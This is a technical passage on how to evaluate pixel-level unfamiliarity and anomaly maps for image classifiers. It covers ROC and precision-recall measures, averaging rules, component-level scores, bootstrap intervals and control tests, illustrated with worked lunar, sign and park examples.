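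*Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* proposes giving every method the same fixed number of fully labelled images for choosing its settings. For unfamiliarity maps, the evaluator would set each method's cut-off on such a tuning set and then score the method once on separate test pictures. All frames from the same drive should go into the same set, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

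Pohland and Tomlin chose the grid size for cropping, the filler for masking and the loss function for reconstruction by performance, and they name no separate tuning set. They list seven fillers for masking and considered the same range for perturbation, but describe no comparable choice for competency gradients. The other methods may therefore have had more chances to score well by luck. Tuning is unlikely to explain why reconstruction loss beats the gradients by 14 points in overall accuracy on the lunar pictures, but it could matter on the park pictures, where the two are less than 2 points apart.

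### Measures that use every cut-off

An evaluator can avoid choosing a cut-off by trying all of them. The cut-off starts above the highest score, where the map flags nothing, and moves down until the map flags everything. Plotting TPR against FPR at each step gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and the area under it is AUROC. Here AUROC is calculated from pairs of pixels instead of pairs of images, and a tie counts as half.

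The precision-recall curve plots PPV against TPR over the same steps. Average precision summarises it by weighting each PPV by the increase in TPR since the previous step:

Average precision = sum of (TPRᵢ − TPRᵢ₋₁) × PPVᵢ

The three rows of the first table, together with the full map that flags everything, are enough for a rough calculation. Joining the points of the ROC curve with straight lines gives an AUROC of 0.93. Average precision is

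0.35 × 0.93 + 0.35 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.17 + 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.51

An uninformative map has an average precision about equal to the prevalence, here 0.04. If the astronaut covered only 1 per cent of the picture and the map kept the same TPR and FPR at each cut-off, AUROC would stay at 0.93 but average precision would fall to 0.33.

When unfamiliar pixels are treated as positive, FPR95 is the false positive rate at the point on the ROC curve where TPR is 95 per cent. In the example it is 20 per cent. Even a value of 5 per cent would leave most flags wrong at a prevalence of 1 per cent. In a 10,000-pixel picture, the map would flag 95 unfamiliar pixels and 495 familiar ones, so about 84 per cent of its flags would be wrong.

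FPR95 is also sensitive to the few unfamiliar pixels that are hardest to find. Suppose a map scores 94 per cent of an astronaut's pixels above everything else in the picture, and the remaining 6 per cent below everything else. Its AUROC is 0.94, but its FPR95 is 100 per cent, because the cut-off has to drop below the score of every familiar pixel to reach a TPR of 95 per cent. Such a poor result is appropriate if the missing 6 per cent matters, but a rover that only needs to know roughly where the astronaut is could use this map without difficulty.

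These measures depend only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score leaves them unchanged. Rescaling each picture's scores separately can change them if the evaluator pools the pixels from all the pictures, because a harmless pixel in an empty landscape may then have the same score as a pixel on an astronaut in another picture.

### ROC or precision-recall curves for rare regions

Saito and Rehmsmeier argued in 2015 that precision-recall plots are more informative than ROC plots when positives are rare, as they are when unfamiliar regions are small. If 1 per cent of pixels are unfamiliar, even a map that finds all of them needs an FPR below about 1 per cent for most of its flags to be correct. Only the leftmost hundredth of the ROC plot meets that condition. AUROC weights the whole FPR range equally, including the rest of the plot, where the map would be of little use to anyone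 acting on individual flags.

In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reject the widespread claim that the area under the precision-recall curve, which average precision estimates, is generally better than the area under the ROC curve for comparing models when the classes are unequal in size. They analyse theoretically how the two areas respond to a model's mistakes.

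Suppose ten pixels are ranked by score, highest first, and the two unfamiliar ones are second and tenth. AUROC is 0.44 and average precision is 0.35. Swapping the first two pixels, which puts an unfamiliar one first, raises AUROC to 0.50 and average precision to 0.60. Swapping the last two instead also raises AUROC to 0.50, but raises average precision only to 0.36. The two corrections improve AUROC equally, but the one at the top of the list improves average precision much more.

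Which is preferable depends on the use. If an operator will inspect only the few highest-scoring regions, only mistakes at the top of the ranking matter. If the rover must avoid every astronaut, the lowest-ranked unfamiliar pixel matters at least as much, but moving it up the ranking raises average precision only slightly.

McDermott and colleagues also warn that the precision-recall area can unduly favour improvements for groups in which positives are more common, and so increase disparities between groups. Similarly, if some pictures show astronauts close up and others show them far away, improvements on the close-ups may raise a score computed over all the pixels more than improvements on the distant figures, although early detection of the distant ones may be more useful to a moving rover. Evaluators can check for this by scoring large and small regions separately.

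Richardson and colleagues (2024) also defend the ROC curve for imbalanced data. They object that the area under the precision-recall curve changes with the class balance, so it is hard to compare between datasets. In the calculation above, for example, average precision fell from 0.51 to 0.33 even though the map separated the two kinds of pixel equally well.

The objections show that average precision isn't always better than AUROC for rare classes, but AUROC alone still isn't enough for someone who has to act on the flags. Publishing the full ROC curve helps with both comparisons between test sets and decisions about individual flags, because a reader who knows the prevalence can use Bayes' rule to convert any point on the curve into a PPV.

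### How PaRCE evaluates its region maps

*PaRCE* compares Pohland and Tomlin's regional competency scores with those of seven anomaly localization methods by AUROC, FPR95 and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance, whereas their earlier work reported rates at an unstated cut-off. The KS distance is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of two sets of scores. For the scores of familiar and unfamiliar pixels, it equals the largest value of TPR minus FPR at any cut-off.

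The table gives AUROC, with FPR95 in brackets, for the comparison between familiar and unfamiliar pixels in OOD pictures.

| Method | Lunar | Signs | Park |
|---|---|---|---|
| GANomaly | 0.56 (92%) | 0.55 (80%) | 0.53 (93%) |
| DRAEM | 0.69 (97%) | 0.62 (85%) | 0.51 (95%) |
| FastFlow | 0.96 (17%) | 0.77 (78%) | 0.83 (72%) |
| PaDiM | 0.98 (9%) | 0.86 (44%) | 0.84 (73%) |
| PatchCore | 0.57 (86%) | 0.50 (100%) | 0.51 (98%) |
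| Reverse Distillation | 0.95 (11%) | 0.62 (79%) | 0.76 (72%) |
| Student-Teacher | 0.95 (32%) | 0.69 (72%) | 0.92 (39%) |
| PaRCE | 0.98 (7%) | 0.89 (54%) | 0.74 (94%) |

PaRCE does best on the lunar pictures, but PaDiM does nearly as well and is about five times as fast. On the signs, PaRCE has the highest AUROC but PaDiM has the lower FPR95, so their ROC curves must cross. This means that PaRCE separates the two kinds of pixel better on average, but PaDiM produces fewer false alarms when the cut-off is set to flag nearly the whole digit.

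In the park, PaRCE and GANomaly have almost the same FPR95, at 94 and 93 per cent, so this metric alone would make PaRCE look as uninformative as GANomaly. But their AUROCs are 0.74 and 0.53, so PaRCE ranks the pixels much better overall. Its FPR95 is high because it gives some of the unfamiliar area very low scores. A few badly drawn segments that hid part of the target would produce this pattern, and Pohland and Tomlin do blame the segmentation.

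Some of the published figures are inconsistent. On the lunar pictures, PatchCore has a KS distance of 0.94 when the familiar pixels come from wholly familiar pictures, but its AUROC is 0.59. A KS distance of 0.94 means that TPR exceeds FPR by 94 percentage points at some cut-off, so AUROC must be at least 0.94. Pohland and Tomlin attribute PatchCore's high false positive rates to the large range of its scores for familiar pixels. A large range can't by itself affect AUROC or FPR95, which depend only on the order of the scores. One possible cause is that the software tried too few cut-offs across that range, so it treated many different scores as ties.

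The park results have the opposite problem. Student-Teacher has an FPR95 of 39 per cent within OOD pictures, so TPR and FPR differ by 56 points at that cut-off. Its KS distance should therefore be at least 0.56, but the paper gives 0.34. PaRCE's KS distance there is 0.16, which would limit its AUROC to about 0.65, but the published figure is 0.74.

For six of the eight methods in the park results, the KS distance falls by about half or more when the familiar pixels come from OOD images instead of wholly familiar ones, while AUROC and FPR95 hardly change. The measures may have been computed on different sets of pixels. If so, the AUROC and FPR95 columns may not show how well the maps separate an unfamiliar region from its surroundings, which is the harder test. The lunar results for PaRCE agree to within about a point, so they are more dependable than those for PatchCore or for the park.

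*PaRCE*'s evaluation removes the doubt about the choice of cut-off. However, it reports neither PPV nor average precision, so it doesn't directly show how many flags would be wrong.

### Measures that use the raw scores

Other measures compare the scores with the mask without sweeping through the cut-offs. The pointing game considers only the highest-scoring pixel in each picture. The picture counts as a hit if that pixel is inside the mask, and the final score is the share of pictures that are hits. Li, Bai and colleagues point out in *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (2020) that a good prediction saliency map doesn't have to cover the whole object, because the model may rely on only a few distinctive parts. The pointing game suits such maps because it checks only one pixel.

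An unfamiliarity map can be scored without a cut-off by checking whether its highest-scoring pixel falls on the new object. A randomly chosen pixel would hit the object about 65 per cent of the time in the park but only 3.5 per cent of the time on the signs, so the evaluator has to report this baseline as well. Maps made of segments also need a rule for ties, since every pixel in the top segment has the same score.

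Relevance mass accuracy is the share of the map's total score that lies inside the mask. For maps without negative values, it equals the soft precision in *AttributionLab*. Relevance rank accuracy is the share of the highest-scoring pixels that lie inside the mask, counting as many pixels as the mask contains. If the mask marks 400 unfamiliar pixels, it is computed on the 400 highest-scoring pixels. Because the number of flagged pixels then equals the number of unfamiliar pixels, PPV, TPR and F1 are equal. But this cut-off depends on the mask, which an operator doesn't have.

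Faruqui and Dubey use three measures for their X-ray maps, with radiologists' boxes as the mask. Top saliency precision is the share of retained pixels (here, the top half of the map) that fall inside a box. All saliency precision is the share of the map's total value inside the boxes, which is the same as relevance mass accuracy. Annotation coverage is the share of boxes in which at least 1 per cent of the pixels are retained.

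An invented version of the lunar map shows how much these measures can differ. Of the astronaut's 400 pixels, 280 score 0.8 and 120 score 0.1. Another 420 pixels, all familiar, score 0.6, and the remaining 9,180 vary slightly around 0.02.

| Measure | Result | Errors it can't detect |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | Hit | Any error beyond the highest-scoring pixel |
| Relevance mass accuracy, or all saliency precision | 35% | Missed parts of the object |
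| Relevance rank accuracy | 70% | Wrong flags below the top 400, and scores too low to cross a practical cut-off |
| Top saliency precision (top half) | 8% | Missed parts of the object |
| Annotation coverage | 100% | Flags outside the boxes |

The 8 per cent for top saliency precision is the highest possible result for this picture, because the top half contains 5,000 pixels and the whole picture has only 400 unfamiliar ones. Annotation coverage has the opposite weakness. A map that kept a random half of the pixels would include about half of every box, far above the required 1 per cent, and so get a perfect score.

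Relevance mass accuracy depends on the zero point of the scale. Adding 0.1 to every score in the example lowers it from 35 to 17 per cent, but the order of the pixels doesn't change, so AUROC stays the same.

The X-ray experiments show such disagreements. Faruqui and Dubey added a training penalty for saliency outside the boxes and averaged the results over seven diseases and seven versions of the penalty. As they raised its weight from 0.25 to 1, all-saliency precision increased, but top-saliency precision and annotation coverage fell. They interpret this as the maps becoming more concentrated and highlighting fewer of the marked regions. If they had reported only all-saliency precision, the change would have looked like an improvement.

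None of the raw-score measures can detect false alarms in an entirely familiar picture. The mask for such a picture is empty, so the pointing game always records a miss, relevance mass accuracy is zero for any map with a positive score, and relevance rank accuracy and annotation coverage are undefined. A map that correctly gives low scores to a familiar landscape can therefore get the same result as one that marks half of it as unfamiliar.

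## Combining scores across pixels, objects and images

A test set produces one map per picture, and the evaluator has to combine the results. One way is to add up the four counts over all the pictures and calculate a pooled score from the totals. Another is to calculate the score for each picture and take the average. The two can differ widely, as in this invented case:

| | Unfamiliar pixels | Correctly flagged | TPR |
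|---|---|---|---|
| Picture A | 2,000 | 1,800 | 90% |
| Picture B | 50 | 0 | 0% |
| Pooled | 2,050 | 1,800 | 87.8% |
| Per-image average | | | 45% |

Both results are correct. Pooled TPR is the probability that the map flags an unfamiliar pixel drawn at random from the whole test set, so picture A has 40 times the weight of picture B. The per-image average weights them equally. That average, 45 per cent, is the better guide for a rover that must notice the astronaut in every picture, because the map failed completely on one of the two pictures. The pooled score is better for measuring what share of all unfamiliar pixels the maps flag.

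Scores differ in how they weight images. Pooled PPV weights each image by its number of flags, so one image in which the map flags nearly everything can dominate the result.

When a test set has several categories, scores are also combined across categories. MVTec AD, a standard benchmark for industrial defect detection, has 15 categories, each with its own training images. *Mahalanobis PatchCore* (2026) therefore computes every score separately for each category, then averages across categories. The test sets range from 42 toothbrush images to 167 pill images, so each toothbrush image has about four times the weight of a pill image.

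### Averages that don't satisfy the formulas

Because Pohland and Tomlin publish per-image averages, their rates need not fit together exactly. The clearest example is segment masking on the speed-limit signs, with an average TPR of 20.32 per cent and an average TNR of 48.44 per cent. At the estimated prevalence of 3.5 per cent, Bayes' rule gives (our arithmetic):

PPV = 0.2032 × 0.035 / (0.2032 × 0.035 + 0.5156 × 0.965) = 1.4%

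The published average PPV is 4.55 per cent, more than three times as high. Bayes' rule would give that value only if the digit covered about 11 per cent of the pixels.

Two invented pictures are enough to produce a similar gap. Each has 10,000 pixels, 350 of them unfamiliar.

| | Flags | Correct flags | TPR | TNR | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture A | 1,000 | 100 | 28.6% | 90.7% | 10.0% |
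| Picture B | 9,000 | 40 | 11.4% | 7.2% | 0.4% |
| Per-image average | | | 20.0% | 48.9% | 5.2% |
| Pooled | 10,000 | 140 | 20.0% | 48.9% | 1.4% |

The two pictures have the same number of unfamiliar pixels, so the average TPR equals the pooled TPR, and the same is true of TNR. But PPV divides by the number of flags, so the average PPV gives the 1,000 flags in picture A as much weight as the 9,000 in picture B.

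For masking, the method of averaging even changes the conclusion. A PPV of 4.55 per cent is above the prevalence, which suggests that a flag is weak evidence of unfamiliarity. The average TPR and TNR imply that it is evidence against it. The other methods differ in how far the two values disagree:

| Speed-limit signs | Published average PPV | PPV from average TPR and TNR (our arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
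| Image cropping | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| Segment masking | 4.6% | 1.4% |
| Pixel perturbation | 12.8% | 7.5% |
| Competency gradients | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Reconstruction loss | 26.2% | 24.3% |

Perturbation and competency gradients have the same published PPV, but the gradients score much higher in the second column, probably because perturbation flags few pixels in some pictures and many in others. The second column only estimates the pooled PPV, since its values combine averaged rates with an estimated prevalence. If a paper publishes the four counts for each picture, readers can calculate both kinds of score exactly.

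### Undefined scores

Averaging over images also requires a rule for undefined scores. TPR is 0/0 in an image with nothing unfamiliar, and PPV is 0/0 in an image where the map flags nothing. An evaluator can count such a score as 0 or 1, or leave the image out of the average.

Suppose a test set has ten lunar pictures. In six, the map flags part of an astronaut, with a TPR of 70 per cent and a PPV of 60 per cent each time. Two more contain an astronaut, but the map flags nothing. The last two show only empty ground, and the map correctly flags nothing.

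| Undefined scores count as | Average TPR | Average PPV |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42% | 36% |
| Missing | 52.5% | 60% |
| 1 | 62% | 76% |

The same ten maps can therefore have an average PPV anywhere from 36 to 76 per cent. Counting undefined scores as 0 penalises maps that correctly leave empty ground unflagged. Counting them as 1 gives perfect precision to the two maps that missed the astronaut. Leaving out the pictures with undefined scores avoids both problems but rewards caution, since a method could get an average PPV of 100 per cent by flagging only a few pixels in its easiest picture. Two methods' averages may then also cover different pictures.

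For TPR, the best rule is to average over only the pictures that contain something unfamiliar, which are the same for every method. The evaluator can report the FPR on wholly familiar pictures separately. For PPV, the pooled score is safer because it is undefined only if the maps flag nothing in the entire test set. An evaluator who still wants a per-image average should leave out the pictures without flags and report how many there were. Pohland and Tomlin don't give a rule for either case.

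Bertoldo, Ameln and colleagues (2024), in *AUPIMO*, propose a score for anomaly localization that avoids undefined cases. They use normal images, which contain no anomaly, only to set the range of cut-offs. At these cut-offs, the map flags on average between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 pixels of a normal image, or 10 to 100 pixels in a million-pixel image. Each anomalous image's score is its average TPR over that range on a logarithmic scale.

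The score ignores wrong flags in the anomalous images, so a map that marks the astronaut and half the soil around it can get a perfect score if it flags nothing in images of empty ground. Bertoldo and colleagues acknowledge this in part, noting that the score doesn't cover segmentation quality. Evaluators of unfamiliarity maps should therefore add the false positive rate on the familiar parts of the anomalous images.

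### Per-region overlap

Per-image averages stop a picture with a large object from outweighing other pictures, but a large object can still outweigh a small one in the same picture. Suppose the 2,000 unfamiliar pixels in picture A belong to a lander of 1,800 pixels and an astronaut of 200. If the map flags the whole lander and misses the astronaut entirely, its TPR is still 90 per cent.

Per-region overlap, a common measure in anomaly localization, gives each object equal weight. The evaluator splits the label masks into connected regions, calculates the share of each region that the map flags, and averages these shares over all regions in all pictures. Pictures A and B together contain three regions, with shares of 100, 0 and 0 per cent, so the overlap is 33 per cent. For the same maps, the per-image average is 45 per cent and the pooled TPR is 87.8 per cent. Bertoldo and colleagues point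 out that pooled TPR is also an average of the regions' TPRs, but weighted by region size.

Because this overlap depends on the cut-off, evaluators plot it against the pooled FPR at every cut-off and measure the area under the curve up to an FPR of 30 per cent. They divide the area by 0.3 so that the highest possible score is 1, and call the result AUPRO or AU-PRO. The limit excludes cut-offs at which the flagged areas are no longer meaningful, but it is still generous. In the lunar example, it would allow 2,880 wrongly flagged pixels around an astronaut of 400 pixels.

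Bertoldo and colleagues show that such a generous limit can hide a model's errors. On the pill images in MVTec AD, the best of their eight models had an AUPRO of 96.7 per cent and an AUROC of 98.7 per cent. Yet in one of their examples, this model gave higher anomaly scores to a normal pill than to a defect on another pill. On their own stricter metric, several models' scores ranged from 0 to 100 per cent across images of zippers.

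Per-region overlap also depends heavily on clean label masks. In VisA, another inspection benchmark, Bertoldo and colleagues found many meaningless specks in the masks, some only one pixel in size. Each speck counts as much as a real defect. If the masks of pictures A and B contained three such specks and the map missed them all, the overlap would fall from 33 to 17 per cent, while pooled TPR would hardly change. A per-image score is less affected because a speck adds little to the total area. An evaluator who uses per-region overlap should set a minimum region size before scoring and manually check the regions it removes.

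The software also affects the score. Two programs can divide the same mask into regions differently, and Bertoldo and colleagues report slightly different AUPRO values from the CPU and GPU versions of one library. They also found that the published code for one model left out the 30 per cent limit, which raised that model's scores.

AU-PRO no longer separates the best methods on the older benchmarks. Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues (2025) report in *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* that leading methods on MVTec AD and VisA often differ by less than one percentage point. Their new dataset has eight inspection scenarios and more than 8,000 images, some with extremely small defects, and the methods they tested averaged below 60 per cent AU-PRO. Scores vary widely between scenarios, and *SuperAD* (2025) reports that mainstream methods fall below 30 per cent on Can and Rice. MVTec publishes labels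 for only part of the test data and scores the rest on its own server, which makes it harder to tune a cut-off on the test labels.

### Component-level measures

Per-region overlap shows how much of each object a map finds, but not how many false objects it reports. Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021), in *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, count both. Their benchmark tests street-scene models on two sets of photographs, one with unfamiliar objects anywhere in the scene and one with obstacles on the road. The measure works on components, which are groups of touching pixels, including pixels that touch only at a corner. The procedure has five steps:

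1. Apply a cut-off to the map. By default, the benchmark uses the one with the best pixel-level F1.
2. Remove flagged components below a minimum size, 500 pixels for unfamiliar objects and 50 for road obstacles.
3. For each labelled component, take all the flagged components that touch it and calculate the intersection over union. Leave out of the union any flagged pixels that lie on other labelled components. The labelled component is a true positive if the result exceeds a threshold τ, and a false negative otherwise.
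4. For each flagged component, calculate PPV, the share of its pixels that are unfamiliar. The component is a false positive if its PPV is τ or less.
5. Calculate F1 from these counts, and average it over values of τ from 0.25 to 0.75 in steps of 0.05.

The adjustment in step 3 is for neighbouring objects. Suppose two astronauts of 400 pixels each stand close together, and the map covers both with one patch of 900 pixels. Ordinary intersection over union for either astronaut is 400/900, or 44 per cent, because the other astronaut's pixels count as errors. The adjustment leaves those pixels out, which raises the value to 400/500, or 80 per cent. Chan and colleagues argue that a car needs to detect all the unfamiliar areas but doesn't need to separate the objects.

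Suppose the image also contains a distant astronaut of 100 pixels that the map misses, and the map wrongly flags two patches of soil of 60 pixels each. Pixel-level F1 is then 1,600/1,920, or 83 per cent. At the component level, with τ at 0.5, there are two true positives, one false negative and two false positives, so F1 is 4/7, or 57 per cent. The component-level score is lower because the missed astronaut and the false patches cover few pixels but make up three of the five components.

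The minimum component size also strongly affects the score. If the evaluator removes flagged components under 100 pixels, both false patches disappear and F1 rises from 57 to 80 per cent. With no minimum, a map with hundreds of single-pixel errors could score near zero, although the errors would hardly affect a rover. The minimum should reflect the smallest object that matters in use and must be the same for every method. Maps that give a whole segment the same value tend to produce a few large patches, so the minimum may affect them less than it affects maps with a separate value for each pixel.

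In the benchmark results, component-level F1 was far below pixel-level F1. The best method on the unfamiliar objects trained its network to be maximally uncertain about other kinds of images. Its pixel-level F1 was 77.4 per cent, and its average component-level F1 was 34.5 per cent. Another method found 243 of the 388 road obstacles at τ = 0.25, but also reported nearly 11,000 false components, or about 34 per image.

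Pixel-level and component-level scores can also rank methods differently. *Open-World Semantic Segmentation Including Class Similarity* (2024) lists the benchmark's leading results for unfamiliar objects as of November 2023. RbA had the largest area under the pixel-level precision-recall curve, at 94.5 per cent, against 90.2 for the paper's own method, ContMAV. But ContMAV had the higher component-level F1, at 63.6 against 51.9. RbA covered the labelled components better, with an average adjusted overlap of 64.9 per cent against 54.6, but its average component PPV was only 47.5 per cent, against 61.9 for ContMAV, so wrongly flagged patches probably explain most of the reversal.

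*Open-World Panoptic Segmentation* (2024) uses both pixel-level and component-level scores in its own benchmark because pixel-level scores evaluate small anomalies poorly. Component-level scores suit the lunar pictures, where an operator wants to know how many astronauts and structures the map flags. They add little on the speed-limit signs because each sign has only one unfamiliar digit. In the park, the unfamiliar region is a place, and a tree in front of the pavilion could split that region into two components without changing what the rover has to avoid.

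### Confidence intervals from resampled images

A test set of 100 pictures with 10,000 pixels each has a million pixels but doesn't provide a million independent tests, because neighbouring pixels usually show the same object in the same light. Maps built from segments make this dependence stronger, since one decision about a segment makes the flags on all its pixels right or wrong together.

Suppose each of the 100 pictures contains an astronaut of 400 pixels. The map flags the whole astronaut in 70 pictures and none of it in the other 30, so TPR is 70 per cent. If the evaluator treats the 40,000 unfamiliar pixels as independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 70 ± 0.4 per cent. But the pixels in each astronaut are either all flagged or all missed, so there are only 100 independent results and the interval is about 70 ± 9 per cent.

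The bootstrap, a standard statistical method, can calculate an interval for any of the scores if the evaluator resamples whole images:

1. Store the four counts, or the full map and mask, for each of the n test images.
2. Draw n images at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
3. Calculate the score on this new set exactly as for the original, whether pooled, per image or per region.
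4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few thousand times.
5. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results as the ends of a 95 per cent interval.

The unit of resampling should be the largest group of related data. For video frames, this is the whole drive. For per-region overlap, it is the image or the drive, because regions in the same image share lighting and background. If the evaluator fixed the number of wholly familiar images in the test set, those images and the rest should be resampled separately to keep both counts fixed.

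A cut-off chosen on separate tuning data stays fixed across resamples. If the cut-off comes from the test images, the evaluator has to choose it again in every resample, or the confidence interval will be too narrow. Even a correct interval covers only the uncertainty from the choice of test images, not disagreement between annotators or variation between training runs. With very few images, the interval is unreliable because resampling can't produce kinds of scenes that the test set lacks.

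### Comparing two methods on the same images

Comparing separate intervals for two methods can hide a real difference. Here are the TPRs of two invented methods on the same five pictures:

| Picture | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 90% | 70% | 50% | 30% | 10% | 50% |
| Method B | 85% | 66% | 44% | 27% | 3% | 45% |
| Difference (points) | 5 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 7 | 5 |

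Resampling the pictures gives an interval of 26 to 74 per cent for A and about 20 to 70 for B. The intervals overlap almost completely because some pictures are much harder than others, but A is better on every picture. In a paired comparison, the evaluator draws the same pictures for both methods and calculates the difference in each resample. The interval for the difference is 3.8 to 6.2 points, well above zero. Five pictures are too few for a real test, but the same reasoning applies to 500.

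Paired resampling also works for pooled scores, which have no separate value for each picture. The evaluator adds up each method's counts over the same resampled pictures, computes both scores from those totals, and subtracts one from the other. With five methods there are ten possible pairs, so an occasional interval that excludes zero may be due to chance. It helps to decide in advance which comparisons matter.

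Readers can't tell from averages alone whether one method is reliably better than another. On the park images, competency gradients lead reconstruction loss by less than 2 points in overall accuracy. That difference would be reliable if the gradients were slightly ahead on nearly every image, but it could easily be chance if each method won by a wide margin on about half of them. Bertoldo and colleagues recommend that papers publish the score for every image and, ideally, show the distribution. This would let other researchers test a new method against an old one without rerunning the old one.

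### Results by size and appearance

An average TPR doesn't show which objects a map misses. On the lunar pictures, competency gradients flagged 51 per cent of the unfamiliar pixels. They could have detected about half of every object, or all of some and none of others. Pohland and Tomlin's description of the maps suggests the second. The gradients did well on structures that looked very different from the empty moon and worse on dark ones that blended into the background. In the park, both leading methods had similar trouble with the familiar-looking gravel. A rover that relied on the gradients could therefore miss dark structures repeatedly.

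These cases suggest that objects are harder to find the more they resemble the training data. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, often found the opposite. They tested whole-image scores, not maps, on images containing artefacts, such as ink marks, that were absent from the training data. When the artefacts were hard to detect, most methods did better if the artefact looked like the part of the image that the classifier relies on. For a classifier of skin lesions, which are reddish, AUROC with the Mahalanobis score was 31.5 per cent higher for red ink than for black ink.

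The name comes from a psychology experiment in which people counting basketball passes between players in white often failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit. Anthony and colleagues tested 40 detection methods on 7 benchmarks and labelled 11,355 images by the colour of the artefact. To check that colour was the cause rather than another difference between the images, they also recoloured the colour charts in some of the skin images and tested the methods on the altered versions.

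They suggest that changes in colour lie largely along directions in which the classifier's features already vary a lot. The Mahalanobis distance gives less weight to such directions, so it may underrate how unusual a colour is. Pohland and Tomlin's competency score uses the same distance, so the maps built from it may have the same weakness, but image-level results can't show whether they do. To find out, an evaluator would have to add the same object to the lunar pictures in different colours and compare the TPRs.

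An evaluator who compared colours only on large objects would miss the effect of colour on detection. According to the supplement to *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, large colour charts were detected almost perfectly whatever their colour, so the analysis includes only charts that cover less than 10 per cent of the image. The Mahalanobis score detected red ink better than purple or black ink with most network layers but not all, so a weakness found with one setting of a method may be absent with another.

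The supplement also reports a significance test comparing AUROC for red and green ink over 25 trained models, with p = 3.28 × 10⁻⁶. This shows that the difference persists when the model is retrained, but the test doesn't resample images. The dataset has only 22 pictures with red ink alone and 22 with green ink alone, so the result is much less certain for new pictures. The estimate for black ink is more reliable because it uses 839 pictures with black ink alone, but comparing it with red still depends on the 22 red ones.

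For unfamiliarity maps, the evaluator should choose the groups before seeing any results. Size can be measured as the object's share of the picture, with limits based on the distance at which the rover has to react. Two simple measures of appearance are how much the object's average colour differs from that of its surroundings, and how much the object differs from the nearest kind of thing in the training data. The second would separate the gravel from the pavilion. Anthony and colleagues used the distance between the average colours of the artefact and the lesion, and counted anything below 90 as similar. Yellow charts, at 86, therefore counted as similar and white ones, at 100, did not, so it is worth checking whether a slightly different limit changes the result.

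For each group, the evaluator should report TPR or per-region overlap with a confidence interval, along with the number of objects and images. Crossing two groupings with three levels each gives nine cells, and some may contain only a few objects. False flags on the soil don't belong to any object, so FPR can't be divided by object size or brightness. The evaluator should use one cut-off for all groups and report its FPR once, so that a higher TPR for bright objects can't come from a looser cut-off.

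## Control tests for a high score

A map can score well against a label mask for reasons unrelated to the model. If the astronauts in a test set are mostly central, bright and sharply outlined, a map of the centre, the bright pixels or the outlines will also match the mask. To rule this out, an evaluator scores control maps on the same pictures, with the same mask, metrics and cut-off rule.

### Controls that don't use the model

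The simplest control is a random map. Independent random values for each pixel are a weak control, because real maps are smooth or made of patches. For a map made of segments, the evaluator can shuffle the method's own values among the segments of each picture, score the whole shuffled test set, and repeat this 999 times. If 3 of the 999 shuffled sets score at least as well as the real maps, the p-value is (3 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.004.

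Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, used pixel noise as a baseline. They trained a model on birds that all had a sky background and dogs that all had a bamboo forest, then checked whether 15 prediction saliency methods marked the background. Their similarity index is 1 for identical images, and random noise scored only 0.000003, so almost any smooth map would score higher. The baseline also didn't help in choosing between their two masks. VarGrad scored 0.075 against a mask that marked the whole background evenly, but 0.98, the highest of all 15 methods, against a mask weighted by attributions for the background alone.

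A centre-weighted map gives every picture the same values, highest in the middle. Suppose pictures of 100 by 100 pixels each contain an astronaut of 400 pixels, which lies entirely inside the central 40-by-40 square in 80 per cent of them and entirely outside it in the rest. Flagging that square in every picture gives an average TPR of 80 per cent and an FPR of 13.3 per cent, so balanced accuracy is 83.3 per cent, slightly above the lunar map's 82.8 per cent in the worked example. A stronger version averages the label masks of a separate tuning set to make the map. This matters for the speed-limit signs, because the 2 is always the left-hand digit.

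An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness and uses neither a model nor training data. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found that its output looks strikingly like some saliency maps that explain predictions. They explain why with a tiny network that applies one three-by-three filter across a picture, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The derivative for each pixel depends only on which of the nearby results are positive. In a uniform area this pattern is the same everywhere, so all the pixels get the same value. At an edge the pattern changes, so the edge stands out even if the filter is random.

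The evaluator should average the edge strength over the segments used in the segment maps, so that the comparison is fair. A plain brightness map is also worth adding for the lunar pictures, since it might miss the same dark structures that competency gradients missed.

### Randomizing the weights

Adebayo and Gilmer's team also tested whether a map depends on what the model has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working down, and recomputed the map at each stage. In a separate version, they randomized one layer at a time and left the other layers' trained weights in place. If the map hardly changes, it can't explain what the network learned.

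Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed this test. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed the same no matter how much of the network was randomised. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The signs of its values became unrelated to the original almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, but the bird in the input image was still recognisable in the map after several more stages. The method multiplies by the input, so the bird's shape remains visible even when the weights carry no information.

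They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until training accuracy exceeded 95 per cent. Such a network has memorised its training pictures and can only guess on new ones. Integrated Gradients maps from these networks still showed the shape of the input clearly enough to mislead an analyst.

Unfamiliarity maps need a modified test. After randomizing the classifier, the evaluator has to refit every component that uses its features, such as the Gaussian distributions in Pohland and Tomlin's competency score or the autoencoder in reconstruction loss. Otherwise the map changes merely because those components no longer match the classifier's features. Even after refitting, the map may still highlight the astronaut, because random networks also produce useful features, as Adebayo and colleagues point out. The map would then still detect novelty, but an evaluator could learn little about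 the trained classifier from its score.

A more direct control changes the training data. The evaluator trains a second model on lunar pictures that include astronauts and computes new maps for the same test pictures. Astronauts are no longer out-of-distribution, so the map values over them should fall. If the values don't fall, they reflect something else about the astronauts, such as their brightness.

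### Pictures with nothing to find

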